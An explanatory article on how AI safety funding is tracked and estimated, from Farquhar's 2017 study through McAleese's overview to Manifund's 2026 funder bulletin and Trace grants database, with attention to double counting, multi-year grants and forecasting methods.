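# Who tracks AI safety funding, and how their estimates are made

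## What a funding estimate counts, and the first estimates

AI safety funding is money for work meant to reduce the risks from advanced artificial intelligence. It pays for technical research, work on policy and strategy, and courses and events that bring new people into the field. No official body publishes a total, and there are only a few estimates, made by individual writers and small organisations. Stephen McAleese published the best known, *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, in 2023 and updated it in January 2025. Manifund, itself a small funder, has run a public database of grants since 2026. Figures for the same year, and sometimes for the same funder, can differ severalfold, and much of the difference comes from what each estimator decided to count.

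There is no official total for AI safety funding because the money comes from foundations, individual donors, companies, universities and governments, and only some of them publish their grants. A foundation may list every grant on its website, while an individual can give privately. A company with a safety team pays salaries rather than grants, and it rarely separates them from the rest of its payroll. A university may support a doctoral student from a general government research budget with no item labeled AI safety. Estimators also disagree about what counts as AI safety. Work on making machine learning systems more reliable, for instance, may or may not count, depending on whether the estimator considers the researcher's purpose or the usefulness of the result.

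### Three ways to get a number

The most common method is to add up published grants. Several funders keep a grants database, a public list with the recipient, amount and date of each grant. Anyone can download it, total the entries on AI safety, and check someone else's total line by line. The total leaves out donors who publish nothing and what companies spend on their own staff.

Asking insiders fills part of that gap. People who work at foundations or advise rich donors know about gifts that are never listed online and about next year's budgets. But outsiders usually cannot verify what they say, and each insider knows mainly one part of the field.

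Companies have no grants to add up, so estimators usually guess how many people at a company work on safety and multiply by the cost of employing one. This is a Fermi estimate, a rough figure made by multiplying a few guessed quantities. It gives a number for spending that would otherwise count as zero, but errors in the guesses multiply too. An estimator who guesses twice the true headcount and twice the true cost per person gets four times the true total. The headcount also depends on who counts as a safety researcher, and a company may define that more broadly than an outsider would.

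### When a grant counts, and how often

Even with perfect records, an estimator has to decide which year a grant belongs in. In a hypothetical case, a foundation approves a $10 million grant to a research institute in November 2024, to be paid in five instalments of $2 million, one each January from 2025 to 2029. The institute spends $1.5 million of each instalment on its own researchers and gives the other $500,000 as small grants to people working independently. It lists those small grants in its own database. The foundation does not add the $10 million grant to its public database until April 2025.

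The $10 million is a commitment, money that a funder has approved or promised and which may be paid over several years. Each $2 million instalment is a disbursement, money that has been paid out. This is a multi-year grant because the payments run over more than one year, but a chart of commitments shows the full $10 million in 2024. The five months between November and April are the publication lag, the time between a grant's approval and its appearance in a public database. Adding the institute's small grants to the foundation's payments would be double counting, because the $500,000 is already part of the $2 million.

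| How the estimator counts the invented grant | Total for 2024 | Total for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments, from a database downloaded in February 2025 | $0 | not yet known |
| Commitments, from a database downloaded in May 2025 | $10 million | $0 |
| Commitment spread evenly over five years, from the year of approval | $2 million | $2 million |
| Disbursements | $0 | $2 million |
| Disbursements, plus the institute's own small grants | $0 | $2.5 million |

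The last row is a mistake, and the first comes from counting too early. The other three are defensible. A commitment total measures how much funders decided to give in a year, and a disbursement total measures how much money reached recipients, so comparing one with the other can mislead.

Double counting is easy to remove here because the institute has a single donor. If half of its income came instead from private individuals who don't publish their donations, half of the money in its small grants would appear in no other database, and an estimator who excluded all the grants would count too little. An estimator therefore needs to know where the intermediary's money came from.

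### The estimates of 2017 to 2020

In the oldest estimate that McAleese's overview cites, *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), Farquhar tried to avoid several of these problems by adding up the budgets of the organisations doing the work instead of funders' grants. The estimate first appeared on the blog of the Centre for Effective Altruism. (Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good with their money and careers. Much early AI safety funding came from donors in the movement.) Counting money where it is spent makes double counting less likely, though Farquhar thought some might remain because there was so much regranting.

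Farquhar counted organisations working explicitly to reduce existential risk from machine superintelligence. For organisations with only a partial interest in the subject, Farquhar estimated a share of their spending from their mix of projects. The estimate excluded mainstream computer science on verifying and controlling software, however relevant it might prove, as well as near-term AI policy. It put spending at $1.75 million in 2014, almost all of it at two organisations, the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California. The total was $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016.

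Farquhar also tried to count money in the year the work was done rather than the year the funding was announced. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, awarded a round of research grants in 2015, and a count of commitments would put the whole round in that year. Farquhar instead assumed that the recipients spent nothing in 2015, 37% in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the remaining 32% later, partly because money takes months to pass through university bureaucracies. For companies, Farquhar estimated the cost of staff. Conversations with researchers gave a rough idea of how much time people at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Google Brain spent on safety, and Farquhar priced each full-time researcher at about $300,000 a year, including overheads and computing. This gave $1.6 million of company spending for 2016, about a quarter of the total. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* acknowledges that,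 under this method, a researcher who leaves a lightly funded nonprofit for OpenAI becomes roughly ten times as expensive, so measured funding jumps even if that person goes on doing the same work.

Later writers quote the study's figure of about $9 million for 2017, which is a forecast that Farquhar made at the start of that year and called "a very loose guess". The main table gives $9.09 million, but a later summary gives $10.5 million. Most of the gap probably comes from the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that ran reasoning workshops. Farquhar left its 2017 budget blank in the table but assumed $1 million for the summary charts. That leaves about $400,000 unexplained. Neither figure includes the Future of Life Institute's next round of grants, which it had already announced.

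The next estimate came from *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021), by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. It put spending on potential risks from AI at $40 million in 2019, about a tenth of the $416 million it attributed to effective altruism as a whole. 80,000 Hours made the estimates in early 2020, a year and a half before publishing them, and relied mainly on Open Philanthropy's grants database. Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025) was then, and still is, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. It often made grants lasting three years or more, and a single large one could distort a year's total, so 80,000 Hours averaged the grants over 2017 to 2019 and made some small adjustments.

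The second part of the estimate was a guess about all other donors to long-term causes and to the effective altruism movement itself. 80,000 Hours assumed they gave $30 million a year, after a rough tally of the medium-sized donors its author knew about, and divided that sum among causes by the author's impression. The published table does not separate this guess from the database figures, so a reader cannot tell how much of the $40 million consists of recorded grants. The estimate leaves out donors whose giving is not explicitly part of effective altruism, a boundary the author admitted was very vague, and it has no line for what AI companies spent on their own safety teams. The author described all the figures as extremely rough and had not checked them with the funders.

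It is hard to tell from the published figures how much AI safety funding grew between 2017 and 2019, because the estimates of $9 million for 2017 and $40 million for 2019 were made by different methods. Some of the apparent growth, more than fourfold, was surely real, since Farquhar's own totals had doubled each year from 2014 to 2016. But both estimates include 2017, and they count its grants differently. The 80,000 Hours average includes the full value of a three-year grant that Open Philanthropy approved in 2017, whereas Farquhar's method would assign to 2017 only what the recipient spent that year. When a field is growing, approvals run ahead of spending, so a total built from approvals is higher. Two other differences make the growth look smaller: Farquhar included company staff, and a three-year average of rising grants is closer to the 2018 level than the 2019 level.

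According to McAleese, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about threats to humanity's survival, that the world spent between $10 million and $50 million on reducing AI risk in 2020. 80,000 Hours later gave a figure at the top of that range. Its profile of the problem, *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, estimates that around $50 million went to reducing the worst risks from AI in 2020. Ord's range is wide enough to be hard to contradict, and it includes the 80,000 Hours figure for 2019 and very nearly includes Farquhar's forecast for 2017. But it does show that spending was in the tens of millions of dollars while companies were spending billions on making AI more capable, which was perhaps the main thing for a general reader to know in 2020.

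### Naik's donation records and the 2023 "Observations" post

Some early trackers collected the data for an estimate without announcing a total. Vipul Naik's Donations List Website gathers donations from foundations and individuals that the donors have made public or agreed to share. Most of the individuals belong to the effective altruism and rationality communities. *Donations List Website*, a tutorial by Naik's collaborator Issa Rice, dates the start of active development to January 2017. Naik paid for nearly all of Rice's work on it, and one reader contributed $645.

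The site has a page for each donor, each recipient, and each donor-recipient pair, so a visitor can see, for example, every grant from Open Philanthropy to MIRI. Visitors can filter most pages by cause, such as AI safety. Because the site combines many donors' records, they can also trace money through intermediaries, which they couldn't do with a single funder's database. Rice once used the site to look for indirect flows from Open Philanthropy to MIRI by finding organisations that had received money from Open Philanthropy and given money to MIRI.

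The same feature makes it risky to add up the site's figures. An organisation that both receives and gives money has a page in each role, so a simple total over all donors would count the money it regrants twice. The filter matches text in each donation's label, and Rice conceded that the labelling was somewhat ad hoc, with the same cause sometimes appearing under different names, so a search for "AI safety" can miss relevant grants. Updates followed no fixed schedule, and some funders' records were incomplete because only part of their data was machine-readable. Other projects still reuse the data. *The GiveWiki's Top Picks in AI Safety for the Giving Season* names it as one big source for a ranking of donors, and Manifund uses it in Trace, its grants database, with a caveat at Naik's request that the data is preliminary and not fully vetted.

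By 2023 there were more funders to follow, and Skoglund and Jona (2023) tried to describe the whole funding landscape in *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety*. They offered what they called hot takes, a by-product of another project. They took numerous data points from other people's posts without vetting the sources, then asked more than five better-informed people for comments. They also said how certain they were about each group of claims. For changes in the funding of effective altruism generally, they were fairly confident that they had reported the numbers correctly but much less confident that the numbers measured what they cared about, partly because organisations account for multi-year grants in different ways.

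This approach picks up money that no database could yet contain. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, expected more interest in AI safety, and Skoglund and Jona passed on a very rough figure of $20 million to $100 million in additional donations for 2024. They also found four new grantmakers that together planned to give $8.5 million to $9.7 million in 2023, across AI safety and other causes, but they could not tell how much of it was new. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, was the main backer of one of the four, Lightspeed Grants, and was already the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a larger grant process. Counting every new fund as new money could therefore overstate growth, since a donor may only have moved money from one fund to another.

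Skoglund and Jona gave no overall total for AI safety and referred readers to McAleese for a fuller account. In July 2023, McAleese had projected that the major funders in effective altruism would spend about 30% less on AI safety that year than in 2022. Skoglund and Jona agreed that spending would probably fall, but doubted it would fall that much, because they thought the projection assumed too little funding from Open Philanthropy.

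## Stephen McAleese's overview and how its total is built

The best-known estimate comes from *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, which McAleese, a software engineer from Ireland, published in July 2023 on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, a forum with many posts on AI safety. He wrote it to explain where people could find funding, so that a lack of it would keep fewer of them out of the field. Much of the post is practical advice about typical grant sizes, application success rates and ways to enter the field. The yearly totals are background to that advice.

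McAleese has updated the post at least twice, adding figures for 2023 and then, in January 2025, figures for 2024. By mid-2026 he had not updated it again, and no newer overview had replaced it. The January 2025 update changed the chart and the spreadsheet behind it, but most of the text still describes 2023, and one fund's 2024 spending is still described as planned. The funder-by-funder figures for 2024 are in a comment below the post and are easy to miss.

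### What McAleese counts

McAleese's post opens by describing AI safety as a field concerned with preventing negative outcomes from AI and making sure that it benefits humanity. For the total, McAleese counts only research focused on reducing risks from advanced AI, such as existential risks. This leaves out work on jobs, fairness, privacy, ethics and disinformation, because McAleese considers research on advanced AI more neglected and more important in the long term. One reader suggested that some ethics research, on political deepfakes for example, might reduce existential risk too. McAleese replied that such problems are more visible and therefore probably less neglected. Neglectedness explains where McAleese would like new money to go, but it is a weaker reason for leaving existing money out of a total.

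Another reader called the opening sentence "a bad definition of 'AI safety' as a field". This reader saw AI safety as one branch of research and development, together with the training, outreach and grantmaking that support it. The reader preferred "AI risk mitigation" as the name for all efforts to prevent an AI catastrophe, which also include protest groups, government task forces and information security projects. The complaint also has some merit for the funding count, because McAleese's counting definition mentions only research, yet the examples of grants in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* include $250,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) to the Campaign for Responsible AI.

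In practice, McAleese decides what to count mostly by who funds it, focusing on funds connected with effective altruism and on the leading AI companies. The total is therefore more likely to include a project on making image classifiers more robust if Open Philanthropy pays for it than if a government research council does.

### Adding up the grants

The core of McAleese's estimate in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* is a bar chart of grants by year from 2014 to 2024. McAleese made it by analysing the grants databases of Open Philanthropy and several other funds, and linked the spreadsheet and the code. The main figures for 2023 total roughly $80 million: about $46 million from Open Philanthropy, about $30 million from SFF and about $4.3 million from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which makes small grants, often to individuals. The July 2023 version had put Open Philanthropy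 at $73 million and SFF at $7 million for 2022, so by these figures Open Philanthropy's funding fell the next year while SFF's rose.

The LTFF figure is partly a guess. The fund granted $6.67 million in 2023 for all its causes, and McAleese assumed that about two-thirds went to AI safety, which would be $4.4 million rather than the listed $4.3 million. The figure is also hard to reconcile with McAleese's other estimates for the fund. The overview puts the fund's AI safety grants since 2017 at about $10 million, but its July 2023 version gave about $5 million for 2022 alone. Subtracting the 2022 and 2023 figures from the total leaves less than $1 million for 2017 through 2021.

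To avoid double counting, McAleese subtracts Open Philanthropy's gifts to the LTFF ($3.1 million in 2023) from Open Philanthropy's total and keeps the LTFF's own grants. The LTFF has also received significant donations from SFF, but McAleese doesn't mention subtracting those, so the chart may count some of that money twice.

McAleese counts a multi-year grant in full in the year it is approved. His example is the $11 million that Open Philanthropy granted in 2021 to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group in Berkeley, to cover five years. A few grants of this size dominate the totals. Open Philanthropy's average AI safety grant is $1.67 million, but its median is only $257,000.

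For a time McAleese smoothed the yearly figures with an exponential moving average, a running average in which recent years count more. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum noticed that the formula gave the current year a weight of only about a third, and McAleese raised it to 0.4. In the reader's recalculation, the unsmoothed totals were $43.2 million in 2017, $4.3 million in 2018 and $63.8 million in 2019. Smoothing was appealing because the 2018 total would wrongly suggest that the field had nearly stopped work. McAleese's current notes explain why Open Philanthropy's bars vary so much from year to year, so the figures are probably no longer smoothed.

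McAleese used a separate cutoff for the FTX Future Fund, the charitable fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which went bankrupt in November 2022. Recipients had to return many donations made after 11 August of that year, so he counted nothing after 1 August. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* gives two figures for the fund, about $20 million for February to June and about $32 million for February to August. Both could be right if the fund gave about $12 million in July, but McAleese does not reconcile them. The chart runs to August, so it presumably uses the larger figure. McAleese warns that this figure could be too high if the fund never paid many of the grants it had approved.

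The biggest exclusion is a cryptocurrency gift of $665 million to the Future of Life Institute in 2021. It is larger than everything McAleese attributes to Open Philanthropy, SFF, the LTFF and the Future Fund together up to the end of 2023. Leaving it out makes sense in a chart of yearly funding, since the institute could not spend that much in a year and the bar would dwarf all the others. But McAleese includes smaller cryptocurrency gifts, $15 million to MIRI and $25 million to the Future of Life Institute, in a category called "Other". For 2024, McAleese instead counts the grants that the Future of Life Institute gives out. The chart therefore includes some money the institute received and some it granted, and a reader cannot tell whether any of it is counted twice.

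### The estimate for company safety teams

The chart leaves out what AI companies spend on their own researchers. McAleese estimated this separately, as what it would cost to run each company's safety team as a nonprofit. McAleese multiplied the size of each team by a typical salary, then doubled the result to cover taxes, benefits, offices and computing. The estimate covers Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Conjecture, a London startup. All the inputs date from 2023, when Anthropic had 164 employees, and are now long out of date.

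McAleese entered ranges instead of single numbers in Guesstimate, a tool that draws random values from each range many times over and reports the spread of results. The answer was $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. Taking the middle of each team-size range gives nearly the same result by hand:

| Company | Safety team, guessed | Midpoint | Cost per person | Yearly cost |
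|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 5–20 | 12.5 | $400,000 | $5.0 million |
| OpenAI | 5–20 | 12.5 | $600,000 | $7.5 million |
| Anthropic | 10–40 | 25 | $600,000 | $15.0 million |
| Conjecture | 5–15 | 10 | $300,000 | $3.0 million |
| Total | | 60 | | $30.5 million |

The team sizes and salaries in McAleese's model are estimates. The only observed numbers are the companies' total headcounts, which McAleese took from LinkedIn but did not use in the multiplication. In comments elsewhere, McAleese estimated that OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future systems smarter than people, had about 20 members, citing its co-leader Jan Leike. McAleese thought an earlier team had only 5 to 10 people, and was pretty sure that far more people at OpenAI worked on near-term problems than on long-term risks. A broader definition of safety would therefore have produced a much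 larger team size and spending estimate.

McAleese's rule of thumb of doubling salaries to estimate total expenses comes from two nonprofits' tax returns. Total expenses were 1.6 times wages at MIRI and 3.3 times wages at Redwood Research, a technical research group. With McAleese's salaries and the midpoint team sizes, the lower ratio gives about $27 million for the four companies and the higher one about $55 million. McAleese also applied the rule unevenly. Anthropic's estimated salary of $360,000 doubles to $720,000, but the table lists $600,000. Exact doubling throughout would raise the hand calculation from $30.5 million to about $33 million.

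The range of $19 million to $54 million is probably too narrow. The low ends for the four companies add up to about $12 million, and the high ends to about $73 million. Guesstimate produces a tighter range because independent errors tend to cancel. If the guess for OpenAI is too high, for example, the guess for DeepMind may be too low. Errors with a common cause cancel less. If two is the wrong multiplier, or if McAleese's idea of a safety researcher is too strict, all four figures are wrong in the same direction. McAleese suspected that the result was too low, because companies such as OpenAI probably spend much more on computing than nonprofits do.

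### Universities and the National Science Foundation

McAleese's estimate for universities has a far wider range. The lower bound, $220,000 a year, includes only academics connected with effective altruism. The upper bound, $64 million, also includes everyone else's contribution. McAleese chose $1 million and called it a conservative estimate.

*An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* argues for a low figure on the grounds that most academic AI safety groups already depend on Open Philanthropy and similar funders, so their budgets are already in the chart. That is a good reason not to count those groups again, but it does not show that other funding for academic safety research is small. McAleese also cites a Fermi estimate by Gavin Leech that puts academia's contribution about equal to effective altruism's. Leech reasons that universities do so much work on neighbouring topics, such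 as robustness and transparency, that a great deal remains even after discounting it heavily.

A figure of $1 million is possible on a strict definition, though it looks low. McAleese mentions a US government fellowship scheme that supports about 2,000 graduate students for $98 million, or $49,000 each. At that rate, $1 million would pay for about twenty students worldwide. In a 2024 comment under *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, McAleese also suspected that the number of people working on AI safety had grown faster in academia than in new organisations connected with effective altruism.

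McAleese then added $10 million for a programme of the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of the basic research at American universities, bringing the academic total for 2023 to $11 million. This addition is hard to reconcile with the original $1 million, because McAleese understood the programme to cover adversarial robustness, anomaly detection, interpretability and "maybe deceptive alignment", and much of that is neighbouring research that a strict definition leaves out. The NSF planned to spend $20 million over 2023 and 2024, of which $5 million came from Open Philanthropy. McAleese had said that the academic estimate would exclude money from such funders. Excluding it would reduce the NSF's share to $7.5 million a year, if the money was spread evenly.

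The July 2023 version put the combined funding from companies, universities and individual donors, which are outside the main funds, at about $45 million. The current version lists the same items, plus two $10 million programmes that companies announced in late 2023, but has no combined total. McAleese's total is therefore ambiguous unless the person quoting it says whether it includes the company estimate.

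### Two totals for 2024

One reader found the presentation of *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* confusing and posted a table of expected funding for 2024, using McAleese's figures and a few other sources. The reader first gave the total as $169 million, then corrected it to $189 million after someone else added up the rows. McAleese later analysed the actual grant data for 2024 and replied with a table totalling $111.2 million.

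| Source of money | Reader's projection for 2024 | McAleese's figure for 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $80 million | $63.6 million |
| Jaan Tallinn (reader) or SFF (McAleese) | $20 million | $13.2 million |
| Future of Life Institute | $30 million | $5 million |
| LTFF | $2 million, without Open Philanthropy's share | $4 million |
| NSF | $5 million | $10 million |
| AI companies' own teams | $30 million | – |
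| UK Foundation Model Taskforce | $20 million | – |
| OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants | – | $9.9 million |
| AI Safety Fund | – | $3 million |
| Manifund | – | $1.5 million |
| Smaller donors | $2 million | $1 million |
| Total | $189 million | $111.2 million |

Three rows account for $75 million of the $77.8 million difference between the totals: the companies' own teams, the British taskforce and the Future of Life Institute. The first two are differences of scope. McAleese's table includes OpenAI's grants to outside researchers but not its spending on its own researchers. The British government had announced £100 million for its taskforce but, as the reader noted, had not made clear how many years the money would cover.

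Readers disagreed about how fast the Future of Life Institute would spend its fortune. One reader assumed that it could get $300 million out of its cryptocurrency and would spend it over ten years, but doubted that it would spend close to $30 million in 2024. On the Effective Altruism Forum, another commenter supposed that it would eventually give away 10% a year of more than $500 million, or over $50 million a year. For the institute's row, McAleese added up the grant programmes it had announced in 2024, got $5 million and marked the figure as uncertain.

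Both tables could still double-count some money. The reader mentioned that the Future of Life Institute had contributed to SFF's grant rounds, so a total that includes both funders in full may count some money twice. Both tables also give the NSF its own row, although Open Philanthropy paid for part of the programme.

The last row of McAleese's table, "Other", is probably too small. When someone asked why Longview Philanthropy was missing, McAleese replied that it was a smaller funder, that much of its money seemed to come from Open Philanthropy, and that "Other" covered everyone left out. "Other" was $1 million in 2024. If the donors Longview advises gave even $20 million more that year, the low end of Skoglund and Jona's range, and that money did not come through Open Philanthropy, McAleese's total missed a large source.

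In McAleese's figures, Open Philanthropy, SFF and the LTFF together gave about $81 million in 2024, almost the same as in 2023. Open Philanthropy's grants rose by more than a third and SFF's fell by more than half. The total may look flat partly because McAleese finished the update within a month of the year's end, when Open Philanthropy had probably not yet published all its 2024 grants.

### Counting people as a check on the money

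McAleese has also estimated how many people work in the field. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (September 2022) estimated about 300 people in technical research and 100 in other work such as policy. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (September 2025) estimated about 600 and 500. The estimates are in full-time equivalents, so two people working half-time count as one.

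For the later estimate, McAleese used Google's Gemini Deep Research, an AI research tool, to find organisations, then visited their websites and estimated the number of staff at each. The technical list totals 620 people at organisations that were still active. It includes Apart Research twice, once with 10 people and once with 40, so the total is too high by one of those numbers. Readers thought there were larger errors in both directions. One argued that McAleese was counting staff at AI safety organisations and missing many academics who do the same work without the label. Another, who worked at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, guessed that only about a quarter of its 25 listed staff did relevant work. McAleese largely accepted both points.

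The new headcount includes 30 technical safety staff at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI, 40 at Anthropic and 10 at Conjecture. With these team sizes and the old costs per person, the company estimate rises from about $30 million to $48 million, not counting any increase in pay since 2023.

The headcount also gives a rough check on the $111.2 million for 2024. About 245 of the 1,100 people worked at government bodies or at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, whose payrolls are outside that total. Dividing the money among the other 855 gives about $130,000 each. By McAleese's rule that a person costs twice their salary, the average salary would be $65,000, less than half the lowest figure in the company estimate. Graduate students in university groups bring the average down, and the headcount dates from nine months after the funding year ended. Even so, many of these people were probably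 paid with money outside McAleese's total, such as university salaries and venture capital.

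## Manifund's funder digest and grants database

McAleese's figures stop at 2024. Newer ones come from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest of who funds AI safety, how to apply and who is hiring. Manifund first posted it in July 2026 and has kept revising it, most recently on 1 November. The compiler admitted to knowing little about current AI safety funding before starting. Like McAleese's overview, the bulletin gives funding figures as background to practical advice. It gives no total.

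A table lists how much each funder gave in 2025, how many grants it made, how much Manifund expects it to give in 2026, and how many of its staff work on AI safety. Footnotes explain most of the figures, so readers can usually tell which are counts and which are estimates. The staff figures are partly estimated too. Coefficient Giving's 75, for example, is the 43 people on its AI-focused teams plus a share of the operations, communications and partnerships staff.

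The table also includes Manifund itself, which Austin Chen founded in 2023 as a platform where people post project proposals and donors decide publicly which to fund. Manifund is listed as accepting donations, so it is describing a field in which it also competes for money. Its own row is easy to check because it publishes its grants, but the total depends on what counts as a grant. The July version gave Manifund 234 grants for 2025, and the November version gives 144, which Manifund describes as distinct projects.

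### The rows and their sums

These are the amounts in the November version, with the basis for each 2026 figure.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | Planned allocation to catastrophic risks |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | Guess from announced plans |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | Target in hiring materials |
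| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | Upper limit it has announced |
| Astralis Foundation | – | $100 million | Job advertisement |
| SFF | $35 million | $64 million | Published recommendations |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45 million | Organisers' forecast for one round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15 million | $40 million | Private communications |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Guess |
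| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $11 million | Ten months of grants, extended to a year |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | – | $10 million | Multi-year pledge, divided by years |
| Manifund | $6 million | $8 million | Ten months of donations, extended to a year |
| Transformative AI Fund, formerly LTFF | $1.2 million | $4 million | Money the LTFF had left when it closed |
| Sum of the rows (calculated here) | $566 million | $1.85 billion | |

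The 2025 and 2026 sums are based on very different evidence. About four-fifths of the 2025 money comes from grants that Coefficient Giving, SFF, Manifund and the LTFF have published. For 2026, only the rows for SFF, BlueDot and Manifund start from a count of money awarded that year. These rows total $83 million, less than 5% of the 2026 sum, and the rest consists of plans, targets and guesses.

These figures therefore don't show that AI safety funding more than tripled in a year. A database of past grants omits any that the funder hasn't published, while an announced plan can include money that the funder never gives. The blank cells also exaggerate the increase. Astralis, a British foundation that pools money from more than a dozen donors, has no figure for 2025, although it deployed over $30 million in its first 18 months. Funding almost certainly did rise a lot, though. SFF's recommendations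 nearly doubled, and BlueDot, a training organisation that had given away almost nothing before 2026, made more than $9 million in grants in ten months.

Some rows also cover more than AI safety. Manifund intends to count only AI safety grants when a funder supports several causes, but it does not define "AI safety". Coefficient Giving's $1 billion is for catastrophic risks, a broader category. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, plans to give "up to $100m in total" across its focus areas, which include animal welfare. The table lists the full $100 million. BlueDot's grants include some for biosecurity.

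Manifund warns that some money appears in more than one row, for instance when Coefficient Giving donates to BlueDot, but does not expect this to change the overall picture much. The measurable overlaps support that view, since they add up to less than 1% of the 2026 total even if Coefficient Giving paid for every BlueDot grant that year. In that case, the BlueDot overlap would be $11 million. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund gave $2.8 million through Manifund's platform from January to October, and the LTFF put about $2 million of its remaining money into Lightcone Commons, a new grant process with its own row.

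The effect on a single row can be much larger. That $2.8 million was nearly 40% of the $7.05 million that donors gave through Manifund in the same period. Overlaps involving Longview are harder to measure because it mainly advises rich donors on where to give. If a donor follows that advice and gives to another fund in the table, the same gift could count in both rows.

### How the forecasts changed

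In July, the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimated that Longview would give $350 million in 2026, second only to Coefficient Giving. The estimate was based on a running total on Longview's website, which rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June 2026. The bulletin's compiler doubled that $177 million increase to cover the full year, then rounded the resulting $354 million down.

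Doubling assumes that the second half of the year will look like the first, and a few large gifts can easily make that wrong. The rise is also doubtful, since a running total can jump when someone brings it up to date. A member of Longview's team put its giving at over $60 million in 2025, more than twice the 2024 figure. If the website counted the same money, at most $29 million is left for all of 2018 to 2024, and 2024 alone could account for nearly all of it. The $89 million was quite possibly out of date or narrower in scope, in which case part of the $177 million was older money.

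By November, Manifund had cut the forecast to $200 million, because Longview had given that as its 2026 target on a hiring page it has since taken down. In a later job advertisement, Longview gave no target and said only that 2026 would be "substantially bigger" than 2025. The $200 million figure is more believable than the earlier forecast, but it is still a target rather than a count. It also fits badly with the website total, because if Longview had moved $177 million by June, it would need only $23 million more to reach its target.

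The forecast for SFF was too low. The July figure of $30 million was the midpoint of the $20 million to $40 million that SFF had announced for the year. In September, SFF recommended about $65 million in its main round alone, for which it had expected $14 million to $28 million. It later lowered the total to $63.1 million, with slightly more expected to be paid out, and the row now shows $64 million. Part of the increase came from Dustin Moskovitz, who joined Tallinn as a second funder and is providing $29 million. But Tallinn's $34.1 million already exceeded the top of the expected range for the round.

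SFF has not yet published the results of three smaller rounds, worth an estimated $6 million to $12 million in total. Two of them are for climate change and animal welfare, so adding them would make the row a less accurate estimate of AI safety funding, though it would record SFF's giving more fully.

Lightcone Commons also turned out larger than expected. Oliver Habryka, who runs the LessWrong forum, announced it in July 2026 as a faster version of SFF's grant process. The organisers expected to distribute $15 million to $25 million in the first round, and the bulletin listed $20 million. They now expect about $45 million but had published no results by 1 November. The bulletin's row leaves out a second round, due to close in mid-December. Tallinn and Moskovitz help to fund both Lightcone Commons and SFF, so a new row does not necessarily mean a new donor, as with Lightspeed Grants in 2023.

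Despite these changes, the July rows add up to just under $1.8 billion for 2026, within 4% of the November sum. Manifund cut Longview's row by $150 million, but it added $59 million to the rows for SFF and Lightcone Commons and created a $100 million row for Astralis. A stable total is therefore weak evidence that the individual forecasts are good.

The Astralis figure may be too high. It comes from an August job advertisement in which Astralis said it had "mobilized" more than $60 million in 2026 and planned to reach about $100 million by the end of the year. In the same advertisement, Astralis gave $100 million in grants as a goal for 2027, which suggests that the 2026 figure is at least partly money raised rather than money given. Organisations that are hiring have some reason to emphasise how much they hope to give, and recruitment material is also among the sources for the Longview and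 Macroscopic rows. The three rows total $400 million.

The compiler's $250 million forecast for the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI, lies between the two figures the foundation had announced, and no calculation for it has been published. The foundation planned to spend more than $1 billion over a year on several programmes, and it was finalising over $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", which covers the safety of AI models but also biological and cyber threats and AI's effects on young people. In July, the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* described the $130 million as grants already made. The November version describes it as grants the foundation was working to finalise, but the forecast is the same. By then the foundation had still not published a list of the grants.

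Estimating a full year's giving from part of the year works better with a record of grants to start from. BlueDot had given about $9.1 million in 2026 by 1 November. At that average rate, it would reach $11 million by the end of December, but its grantmaking was speeding up. It awarded nearly $1.2 million in the 17 days before 1 November, and if it kept up that pace, the year's total would be about $13 million.

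A multi-year pledge is harder to turn into a figure for one year. The GTR AI Safety Fund is the grant programme of a Berlin foundation. Its co-founder, the investor Jan Beckers, committed €50 million over three to seven years in September 2026. Manifund converted this to €7 million to €17 million a year and entered about $10 million for 2026. The fund will probably give less than $10 million in 2026 because it launched with less than four months of the year left.

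### Trace

In August 2026 Manifund launched Trace, a public database of individual AI safety grants. While working on the bulletin and other projects, its makers had repeatedly faced questions such as how much money an organisation had raised and when. According to *Announcing Trace*, the database at launch covered $2.8 billion of AI safety funding since 2003, in over 4,500 grants from over 700 funders to more than 1,800 recipients. Visitors can look up a funder or recipient, download all the grants and submit corrections.

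Manifund listed 25 sources for Trace in late August, two of which it had not yet added. Software collects the data from most of them. The sources include funders' own grants databases, the older Donations List Website, and American nonprofits' annual tax returns, which can show grants that a foundation does not advertise. They also include recipients' own disclosures, which can reveal gifts from donors who publish nothing.

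As with the Donations List Website, adding up the downloaded grants risks double counting. For example, Tallinn's list of donations and SFF's list of grants are separate sources, but Tallinn pays for most of what SFF recommends.

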